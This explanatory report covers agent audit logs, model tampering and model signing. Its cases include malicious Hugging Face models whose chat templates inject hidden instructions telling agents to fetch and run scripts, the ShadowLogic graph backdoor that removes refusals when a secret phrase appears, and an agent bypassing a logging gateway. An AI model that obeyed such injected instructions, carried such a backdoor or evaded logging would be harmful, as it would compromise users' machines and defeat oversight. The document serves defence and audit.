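The researchers got much better results by comparing each record with a ledger that their sandbox kept outside the harness. In the strictest test, whose rules they fixed before the records existed, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. However, the researchers controlled the ledger. A company that runs both the agent and the ledger could falsify both the records and the ledger.

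#### Mediation and cross-checks

A log is more complete if every tool call goes through a gateway that the agent can't avoid, and the gateway writes the entry. This is called mediation. The gateway also records actions that only read data, such as looking up a customer, and it can block forbidden actions.

Mediation fails if the agent can bypass the gateway. The booking agent could find the database password in its workspace and connect directly, and the gateway would not record the connection. Before relying on a gateway, the developer has to remove that password, restrict the sandbox's network access and make sure the browser has no separate connection.

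A gateway may also record only some types of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that NovaFabric captured every model call and tool call expected in its tests, but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios were supposed to produce. The rest was from event types that the system did not yet record.

Alternatively, the developer can compare the log with records kept by somebody else, matching the agent's refunds against the payment company's list and its emails against the mail provider's. The developer has to check for refunds missing from the log and also for logged refunds missing from the payment company's list, which may never have happened.

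This works even if the agent has avoided the gateway, but it finds problems only afterwards, and only where an action left a trace with another party. An agent that read a thousand customer records would not appear on the payment company's list. The second record can also be ambiguous. In a hypothetical case from Yue Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent shares its email account with people, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. Giving the agent its own account would settle the question.

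The booking developer needs both methods. The gateway should handle every tool call, and a weekly comparison with the payment and email records would show whether anything had bypassed it.

### Public blockchains and ordinary transparency logs

An operator can also publish its roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The Agent Flight Recorder does this for every 100 entries, publishing a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root, but none of the entries' content.

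Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees on a test network and used assumed prices to estimate the cost of protecting 100,000 entries. It would be about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. If the agent produced one entry a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to change recent entries before the next root was published.

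They argue that a blockchain is worth using when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to keep the log. Otherwise, they recommend simpler methods. A hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Partners who have already chosen an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler.

That advice is reasonable, but the paper's case for the blockchain is weaker than it looks. The paper describes the blockchain as the only configuration it evaluated that allowed neutral verification without an agreed intermediary, but it tested no transparency log or timestamping service for comparison. The two sides still have to agree on which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or an operator could publish a second history from another account. The blockchain also preserves only the roots, so if the operator loses or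 withholds the entries, the other side can prove little more than that a log existed.

A timestamping service signs a digest together with the time. According to *Mandato*, EU law presumes the integrity of data timestamped by an officially qualified provider, which could matter more in court than a blockchain entry. But the service will sign two conflicting histories if an operator submits both. For the booking platform, an ordinary transparency log with a few independent witnesses addresses that problem more directly.

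### Erasing personal data from a sealed log

If a customer asks the platform to erase her data, the developer can't delete her log entries without breaking the chain. The usual solution is to store a digest of her personal details in the log and keep the details, encrypted, in a separate store. The developer can then delete the encrypted details or the key that unlocks them, and the chain still verifies.

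*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents. The system clears the encrypted contents of old log entries but keeps the entries themselves, with the decision and its outcome. It also adds a new entry to record the erasure.

A deleted key can sometimes be recovered, because software often computes many keys from one. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a master key to compute a key for each batch of 100 entries, then uses each batch key to compute a key for every entry in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, since anyone who has the batch key can compute the entry's key again. Deleting the batch key fails for the same reason if the master key still exists. A separate random key for each customer would be simpler to erase, provided that the developer also deletes every backup.

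The digest that stays in the log may itself count as personal data. Beshane notes that hashing does not hide information that is easy to guess, so a short request such as "Cancel Anna Berg's booking for 6 March" is as exposed as a hashed email address. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and storing the number with the text. Once the developer deletes both together, nobody can test a guess against the digest.

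This removes most of the practical risk but doesn't fully settle the legal question, because the entry may still contain a time, a tool name and a booking number that somebody could connect to the customer. *aiAuthZ* presents erasure and an unbroken audit history as compatible. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious, and say that compliance with the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how easily people could link the remaining metadata, and how long the organisation keeps it.

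Erasure also lets a dishonest administrator destroy evidence without breaking the chain. The developer should suspend deletions that affect an open investigation, record who requested each deletion and why, and require a second person to approve it.

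## What counts as tampering with a model

The booking agent's log can record the model's version and a hash of every file, but matching entries don't prove that nobody has tampered with the model. If the developer replaces Claude with an open-weight model from a public hub, an attacker may have altered the files before the developer computed the first hash.

### Three meanings of model integrity

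People use "model integrity" for three different properties:

- **Unchanged files:** every model artifact is identical, byte for byte, to a reference copy.
- **Origin:** the files come from the claimed source, by the claimed steps.
- **Behaviour:** the model does what its supplier tells users it does.

Files can be unchanged and still be malicious. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that a model in the public library of Ollama, a tool for running models at home, had the same hash as a malicious file from Hugging Face, which means the two files were identical.

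A model's files can change even when they come from the expected publisher, for example because the publisher corrected its own configuration file. A model can also behave wrongly when its files are unchanged and come from the expected publisher, since the company may unknowingly have trained it on poisoned data. And a model can behave exactly as advertised even though a stranger has added a Windows trojan to the end of its file, in a part the loading software doesn't read.

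A workable definition of tampering is a change to a model artifact, or to the process that produces it, that is either unauthorised or misrepresented to the people who rely on the model. The definition includes misrepresentation because an attacker who publishes a booby-trapped copy may have had permission for every edit. Open-weight licences often let anyone modify a model, and the owner of a hub account may edit their own uploads.

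### Five hard cases

| Case | Files match the original? | Origin as claimed? | Behaviour as described? | Tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's compressed copy | No | Yes, if the stranger describes the steps honestly | Roughly | Not if the description is honest |
| A fine-tune that removes refusals | No | Yes, if labelled | Yes, if labelled | Not if labelled |
| A provider's silent update | No | The provider is right, the version may not be | Perhaps not | Only if the provider promised a fixed version |
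| A changed chat template with identical weights | Only the weights | Depends on the label | Depends on the change | Only if unauthorised or misrepresented |
| An employee who trains in a hidden behaviour before release | Yes | The company is right, the steps are not | No | Yes |

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 9 billion weights takes about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4.5 at 4 bits. The conversion changes almost every byte, so the new file's hash can't match the original's, and a user can't tell from the mismatch whether whoever converted the file changed anything else. If that person recorded the tool and settings, the user may be able to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Otherwise the user has to judge whether the person is trustworthy. KIberblick suggests checking who runs the account, how long it has been active and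 whether anyone can trace how the file was made, and warns against relying on download counts or likes.

Models without refusals are common and usually labelled as such. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Such a model may be dangerous, but its label is accurate. If a company put it behind a customer chatbot and described it as the original model, that would be tampering under this definition, although nobody had changed the file since it was uploaded.

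Whether changing a hosted model counts as tampering depends on what the provider promised. Users of a model named "latest" can expect it to change. Replacing the weights behind a fixed version name misrepresents them, even if the new model is better. The booking developer's test results from the old model no longer apply, even if some people would not call it tampering when a company changes its own product. Repositories on a hub can change in the same way, so KIberblick recommends recording both the hash and the commit, which identifies one version of the repository.

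Changes to a chat template are often benign. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson compared the templates displayed on Hugging Face repositories with those inside the files and found only differences of style or structure, or adjustments for other software. But Pillar Security (2025) showed that an attacker can have the website display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one, so a mismatch is a reason to read the template. Pillar Security told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem in June 2025. It reports that neither classed it as a direct vulnerability in its platform and that both left users responsible for vetting models.

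Tampering by an employee who trains the model is the hardest kind for anyone outside the company to detect. The released files are unchanged, the signature is genuine, and the model went through the normal release process. The company authorised the employee to train the model but not to plant the behaviour. A record of the training steps would be false, but only someone who could compare it with the actual run would notice. If managers had ordered the behaviour and hidden it from customers, the employee would have been authorised to plant it, and it would count as tampering only because the company misrepresented the model.

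### Where an attacker can interfere

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, identify points of attack from the training data to the chips that run the model. Adding packaging, downloading, loading and memory gives this map:

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | The ability to publish text that the developer will collect |
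| Architecture code or automated design tools | The structure of the network | The ability to change the code or the tool |
| Training run | The weights | An account on the training systems |
| Published weights | The weights, through more training or direct edits | A downloaded copy and some computing power |
| Compiler or export tool | The computational graph, during conversion | Control of the tool |
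| Packaging | The chat template, loading code or unread parts of a file | A downloaded copy and a hub account |
| Download | Which files the user receives | The publisher's account, or a new account with a similar name |
| Loading software | What the computer does while reading a file | A user who opens the attacker's file in a flawed program |
| Chips | The circuits that do the arithmetic | A role in designing, making or programming them |
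| Running memory | The weights after loading | Usually code on the same machine, which can sometimes flip individual bits |

Tampering with packaging takes the least skill and access of these, because an attacker doesn't have to get into the original developer's systems or know how to train a model.

The timing of a check matters as much as the method. If publishers hash the files after export, they won't detect changes made by a compromised export tool. Users who check the hash before loading the model will also miss any later change in memory.

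### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call functions, so opening a pickle file can run a program unless the loading software restricts what the file may do. Many older files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are in this format.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as a Qwen2 language model but held no real weights. It contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded it. People or programs downloaded the repository 108 times in three days, and no scanner on Hugging Face had flagged it. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found files labelled as weights that searched the computer for sensitive information when she loaded them. Hugging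 Face had flagged that repository as unsafe, but anyone could still open it.

Some repositories also include Python code for models with an unusual design. A setting named `trust_remote_code` lets the loading software run that code. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarises an investigation by Pluto Security into 31 malicious repositories that relied on this setting. The repositories ran hidden cryptocurrency miners, and some gave the attacker remote access. The most popular one, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model at all. The site's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did.

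Safetensors, a safer format, stores the weights as plain numbers, with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers). The file contains no instructions to run, and the loader rejects any file with bytes that the header doesn't account for.

GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, doesn't normally run code on loading either. According to the security company JFrog, the only publicly known case in which a GGUF template ran dangerous code on loading involved old versions of the program llama-cpp-python. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

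These formats protect only the file they describe. A safetensors file can sit beside malicious loading code or an altered chat template, and its weights can encode a backdoor. The format also doesn't protect a user who follows an instruction to run a separate script.

A GGUF file usually contains the weights and the template together, so one hash covers both. With safetensors, the template is normally in another file, so the developer has to hash the whole repository to cover both.

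### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face by Malspark, a security project, on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, from two accounts. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

Both accounts altered chat templates. A GGUF template runs in a restricted environment and normally can't access the operating system, so the attackers used it to add instructions to the model's input that never appear in the chat window.

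The account Mir2k also put a Windows trojan at the end of a GGUF file, after the last tensor. The model still loaded and answered normally, because the file's header records where each tensor begins and ends, and the loading software reads nothing past the last one.

One of Mir2k's two models held the trojan as an ordinary program, followed by half a megabyte of filler that would defeat a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a program. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that antivirus programs didn't flag the live files in Malspark's tests. According to Hugging Face's documentation, as reported by KIberblick, its malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which would leave out many language models.

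A trojan hidden in a model file is harmless until something starts it. Mir2k uploaded models containing a trojan on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan without the template that triggered it, and a review of the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

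The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Backdoors usually have rare trigger phrases, but this one would fire constantly, which suggests that the attacker cared more about reaching many machines quickly than about staying unnoticed. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. The booking agent runs commands without confirmation by default, so it would have been a suitable target on a Windows workstation. Malspark couldn't recover the script, and nobody has reported what it did.

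Independent confirmation is partial. On 29 November, KIberblick found the hash of one timdedid file in Ollama's public records, on a page showing 173 downloads, which confirms that the file was in circulation. It also found through Hugging Face's interface that the site had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick didn't download the model or analyse the trojan, and the account of what the trojan can do comes from Malspark alone. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds technical details, also from Malspark.

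Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, and that a later check showed 2,807 downloads. Disabling a repository doesn't remove the copies people already have.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and the article says that Hugging Face doesn't count people. It then treats the figure as an upper limit on the number of affected users, but the true number could be higher, because a company can download a model once and copy it to fifty computers, and the count leaves out Ollama. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

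### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that HiddenLayer discovered on 7 May. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

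Nobody had altered OpenAI's files. The attack worked because users thought the repository came from OpenAI, and comparing the account name with the one on OpenAI's website would have exposed the mistake. Checking a hash would have been little help, because the script looked up its next command on a public website, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-generated, which is good evidence that those likes were fake. Fake downloads are therefore probable too, but HiddenLayer gives no separate evidence for them and no estimate of the real number. In *A fake OpenAI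 repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers.

Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms and removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, all uploaded two weeks earlier.

### ShadowLogic and changes to the computational graph

ONNX is a common format for moving models between different kinds of software. It stores a model's weights along with its computational graph, which describes the model's calculations. An attacker can edit the graph to add a step that runs only when a trigger appears, without changing any of the trained weights.

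Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used this method to switch off a model's refusals. They gave the model 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones that it refused, and recorded its internal values at each layer. At the layer where the two groups differed most, they computed a direction from the difference between the averages:

v = α (m_harmless − m_harmful) / ‖m_harmless − m_harmful‖

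Here m is the average of the internal values for each group, the double bars give the length of the difference, and α sets the strength. The altered graph uses v to change the model's internal values only after it detects a secret phrase in the prompt.

With the phrase, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, two small open-weight models. The change added roughly 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response, or about 1.2%, which a user wouldn't notice. Ordinary answers looked the same as before.

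Removing refusals would be of limited use in attacking the booking platform. But Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which an altered graph made Phi-3 mini output a fixed phrase. If an attacker could make the model output a valid tool call instead, they might be able to cancel bookings.

A hash of the complete model would reveal such changes because they alter the graph, and Schulz and colleagues recommend using one. Their statement that traditional checksums are ineffective against them is true only of checksums on the weights. This matters in practice because large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, whose hash would still match.

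Retraining may not remove a backdoor of this kind. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights in image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. A backdoor in the network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. The reset erases what the model has learned but leaves the extra branch in place. Schulz and colleagues didn't test whether ShadowLogic survives further training in a language model. A team could replace an altered graph by rebuilding it from the original architecture code, if the code and the export tool are sound.

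People aren't good at spotting the extra branch. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one.

### What the counts show

Estimates of how common tampering is depend heavily on what researchers looked for. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports an unrelated campaign that JFrog found within days of Malspark's scan. The campaign used Spaces, Hugging Face's demonstration pages, to send people to malware hosted elsewhere.

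| Source | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | Malicious templates in GGUF models | None in about 157,000 models |
| HiddenLayer, May 2026 | Repositories with the fake Privacy Filter's script or a close copy | 7 |
| Antipov, October 2026 | Repositories with malicious loading code | 31 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models | 5 in 3,273,389 repositories |
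| TechRadar, November 2026 | Fake game-cheat pages and linked model repositories | 3,501 Spaces and 201 repositories |
| Childress and colleagues | Models that the security company Protect AI's scanner flagged as unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 |

Malspark's rate is about one repository in 650,000. The scan found something only in GGUF models, which Faisal reports were in just 226,310 of the repositories, and the rate among those is about one in 45,000. Neither rate includes malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter, or backdoors in the weights, which a search of templates and leftover bytes can't find.

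Protect AI's total has the opposite problem because it includes findings that nobody has confirmed. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious graph branches can be triggered.

The difference between Hodgkinson's scan and Malspark's doesn't establish that attacks increased during 2026, because Hodgkinson read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file and couldn't have seen a trojan at the end. He could have seen a malicious template, though. Malspark's scan found five, which shows that attackers have since used a method he had called plausible but unexploited.

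The booking developer's chance of downloading a malicious model can't be worked out from the counts, because it depends on whether the developer follows a link from the original publisher or searches for an "uncensored" version from an unknown account. All five of Malspark's models were of the second kind.

There is some direct evidence that malicious models ran on other people's computers. According to Antipov, Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining for the attacker at the same time and stop about six minutes later. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

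## Signing models and recording where they came from

An open-weight model may pass through a hub, a third party's copy and a colleague's laptop before a developer loads it. Model signing lets the developer check that the files match those the publisher released.

### The signed manifest

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The procedure has five steps:

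1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model package.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signature file beside the model, without changing the model's own files.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

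According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for software that implements the signing format, the list of files and hashes goes into an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes a bundle that contains the envelope and the public key or certificates needed to check the signature.

Signing the whole list of files protects more than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one genuine release with the chat template from another, and every signature would still be valid.

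Suppose the developer downloads a model with four files. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be2 | 4be2 |
| Tokenizer | 19d7 | 19d7 |
| Configuration | a03c | a03c |
| Chat template | e651 | 70fb |

The chat template doesn't match, so the developer shouldn't load the model. An attacker could change the manifest's last entry to 70fb, but that would invalidate the manifest's signature. If the publisher had signed only the weights, the manifest would have one row and the check would succeed.

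| What happens | Publisher signs all four files | Publisher signs only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights | Caught | Caught |
| Someone swaps the tokenizer's numbers for "paid" and "refunded" | Caught | Passes |
| Someone changes the configuration so that it loads extra code | Caught | Passes |
| Someone adds hidden instructions to the chat template | Caught | Passes |
| Someone adds a fifth file | Caught if the software rejects unlisted files | Passes |
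| The publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data before signing | Passes | Passes |

Google recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when a team chooses it for an application, and when anyone trains it further. Otherwise, a team could fine-tune a tampered model and put its own valid signature on the result.

### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A publisher can create one pair of keys and use it for years. This requires no outside service, but the publisher has to guard the private key throughout, and users need a genuine copy of the public key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, accounted for more than 99% of signature failures in 2023 on both Maven Central and PyPI, the main registries for Java and Python packages.

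Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for a long-lived key. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys for each signing, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate that connects the public key to the publisher's identity and expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. To verify the model, the developer specifies which identity to expect and which provider should have confirmed it.

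The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so the signature remains usable after the certificate expires. Publishers can also search the log for signatures in their own name. If a thief took over a publisher's account and signed a model, the signature would appear in the log, but someone would have to check the log to find it.

With Sigstore, a publisher has to guard an account instead of a key, and users also have to trust Sigstore and the identity provider. This is probably a good trade for a small publisher. A large company with special hardware for storing keys may prefer to keep using its own keys, and OMS supports both.

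### Experiments on partial signing

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper (the script that prepares the model's input and processes its output) and puts two hashes in a settings file that the wrapper reads. If a keyed hash of the marker and an ordinary hash of the wrapper both match the stored hashes, the wrapper alters the model's answer. In the main tests, it added a harmless banner.

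The attack needs both files, so a reviewer who reads only one may see nothing suspicious. Using fifteen models and seven datasets, the researchers compared it with a clean version and with simpler attacks that used only the wrapper or only the settings. They counted an attack as successful if the altered output was still visible at the end.

| Defence | Success of the combined attack across the fifteen models |
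|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Scanning the settings file | 71–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69–78% |
| PromptShield, which looks for suspicious text | 66–76% |
| Signing the model but not the wrapper or settings | 73–82% |

The last row is odd because a signature on the weights has no effect on an unsigned wrapper, so the attack should succeed as often as it does with no defence. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to the way software displays, reads or filters the output, but checking a signature does none of these things. The lower rate is therefore poor evidence that partial signing gives partial protection.

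The attack also requires a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, which the download doesn't include. An ordinary victim wouldn't have the key, so the hidden behaviour would stay off unless the attacker could also change the victim's settings. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key, but a reviewer could spot it more easily.

Arif and colleagues argue that signing the wrapper and settings along with everything else blocks the attack "by construction". They didn't measure this, but it follows from how hashes work if the attacker changes the files after an honest publisher has signed them. In their scenario, however, the attacker is a developer who uploads the whole package and could sign every file. The check would then fail only if the user expected a different signer.

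### Signed originals and unsigned copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, often from somebody other than the original publisher. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the quantised copy. The person who made it can sign it, but that signature shows only who made the copy, not whether they added a backdoor.

The developer could check a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often this is possible. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything a user would need to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but all 198 lacked a full record of the build environment, which includes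 the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings.

The result of zero is partly due to the test's design, because GGUF has no field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the details in the model cards, they reproduced one file, which was not among the four 4-bit files. They then supplied two missing details: how the converter rounds when it multiplies and adds, and which number format it uses for each tensor. With these, the weights in seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor.

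A publisher could record both details with almost no drawback. Switching to the rounding setting that gave the same output on both kinds of processor worsened one model's score on a text-prediction test by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. The publisher would also have to supply the exact calibration data, which are statistics on which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, they differed slightly, and 141 of 335 tensors in the converted model changed.

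An exact match shows that the converter didn't tamper with the model, but the original model may still be malicious. Attackers can design weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave after an ordinary conversion.

### Provenance records for training

Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and which steps, inputs and people produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security framework for software builds, defines a form of provenance that a team can adapt to training. An in-toto statement can hold this record too. If the booking developer fine-tuned a model on old support emails, the record might contain:

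| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Hashes of the base model and of 12,000 support emails |
| Code | The exact version of the training script |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed |
| Builder | The service that ran the training |
| Output | Hash of the new weights |

The record is more credible when the training service writes and signs it automatically, because a developer who writes it by hand can enter anything. SLSA's higher levels require the build service to generate the record and protect it from the people who use the service. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes similar records for language models, plus a check that blocks any model without an approved record from running.

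If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the developer can search these records for every model that used it. The hash identifies the emails but doesn't show whether an attacker wrote any of them, and an attacker who controls the training service can sign a false record.

### Why repeating a training run proves little

Checking a large model's training record by repeating the training and comparing the weights costs too much, and the publisher may not release the data. Even an honest repeat usually gives slightly different weights, because of the same rounding differences that can change a model's answer at temperature zero, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated.

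An auditor can check small parts of the run instead. The trainer saves copies of the model at intermediate stages, called checkpoints, and the auditor repeats the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that researchers have done only limited tests of such methods, and describes a way to cheat. A trainer could hide precomputed weights in the training data and submit code that copies them into the model. The auditor would get a perfect match, so someone also has to inspect the code.

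Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the rounding problem in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that performs additions in the same order on every supported machine. It released the data, the code, a hash for each training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single computer and check that the result matches exactly.

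The fixed order made training about five times slower than ordinary optimised software on the same six machines. It also relies on Gensyn's proprietary library, so auditors depend partly on software from the company they are checking.

Checking the whole run is harder. The model trained on about 400 billion tokens at 4.7 million a step, or roughly 85,000 steps. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one of Gensyn's training chips would take about 15 minutes to replay a step and more than two years to replay them all. They propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. An auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have about a 1% chance of finding a single altered one, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can plant a backdoor. Their claim that a single final hash "definitively proves" the training went as declared holds only once auditors have checked every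 step.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a method with lower overhead. At each update, their software adds fingerprints of the weights and data to a signed hash chain, and it replays a random sample of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The low overhead depends on assuming that the trainer can't forge or modify a deliberately scrambled program running on the trainer's own computer. This is a strong assumption for a well-funded trainer, who can study the program for as long as they like.

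A zero-knowledge proof would not need such a program. It lets a trainer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than running a finished model, partly because the proof has to cover every update to the weights and every random choice of data. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights. Gensyn's model has 160 times as many weights and is still small by current standards.

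### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software libraries and licences. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. A provenance record describes how a particular training run turned its inputs into the finished weights, which a bill of materials may leave out.

The developer can verify some entries in the bill of materials. For example, a hash will show whether the listed base model is the one its publisher released, but not whether training started from that model. If a publisher leaves out a dataset, nothing in the bill will reveal the omission. Signing the bill shows only who made the claims in it.

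Many publishers don't say what their models were built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. The dataset figure is the clearer evidence of missing information, because every model was trained on data but some have no base model.

### Who signs models

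When the OMS specification launched in 2025, HiddenLayer, which helped write it, reported that NVIDIA was signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google was building a prototype for its model hub, Kaggle.

There seems to be no recent public count of signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* examined Hugging Face repositories that received 2.02 million commits (saved sets of changes) in 2023. Users signed about 1,240 of those commits, or 0.06%, and Hugging Face could verify only 296 of the signatures. These figures predate OMS and cover commits rather than complete models, so they are a poor guide to how many models are signed in 2026.

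Maven Central requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. A model hub that wants publishers to sign should probably require signatures and check each one when the files arrive.

Signing also helps only users whose software checks the signature. In the instructions from Maruseac and colleagues, the user installs a separate package and runs a separate command to check it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs verify models on upload and that training software sign them automatically when saving them. The booking developer should assume that a download tool doesn't check signatures unless its documentation confirms that it does.

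### Whether the signer deserves trust

Signing a model is an improvement even though, as critics often object, it largely just moves the developer's trust to the signer. Without a signature, the developer has to trust the publisher and everyone who could have changed the files on the way.

A file with a valid signature can still be malicious. A thief may steal the signing key. After hackers broke into NVIDIA in 2022, criminals used two of its stolen code-signing certificates to make malware look genuine. An impostor may use a similar name. The account that published the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed its files under its own identity. An insider may also abuse their position. In 2024, a volunteer who had spent years earning the trust of xz-utils, a widely used open-source project, put a backdoor into its releases.

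Requiring several signatures makes a single stolen key less useful. The publisher could sign the model, and an independent laboratory could sign the same manifest after testing it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that verification could become slow when dozens of parties sign. This seems unlikely if they all sign one manifest, because the user's software only has to hash the large files once, and each extra signature takes very little time to check. The bigger problem is that a second signature adds little if its signer hasn't checked anything.

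A publisher can revoke a key to announce that users should no longer trust it, but this works only if users' software checks for revocations. If the key was stolen, the publisher also has to decide what to do about older models signed with it. A trusted timestamp, such as one from a public log, shows whether a signature was made before or after the theft.

Neither measure stops an insider who is allowed to sign. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each release, so that one dishonest employee or one hijacked account can't approve a release alone. The second person needs the provenance record, to confirm that the weights came from the approved data and code, and the results of tests on the finished model, because they can't judge a model by looking at its weights.

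The training systems need protection as well, since an attacker who controls them can change a model before anyone signs it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack an AI company and five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up a programme to detect insider threats.

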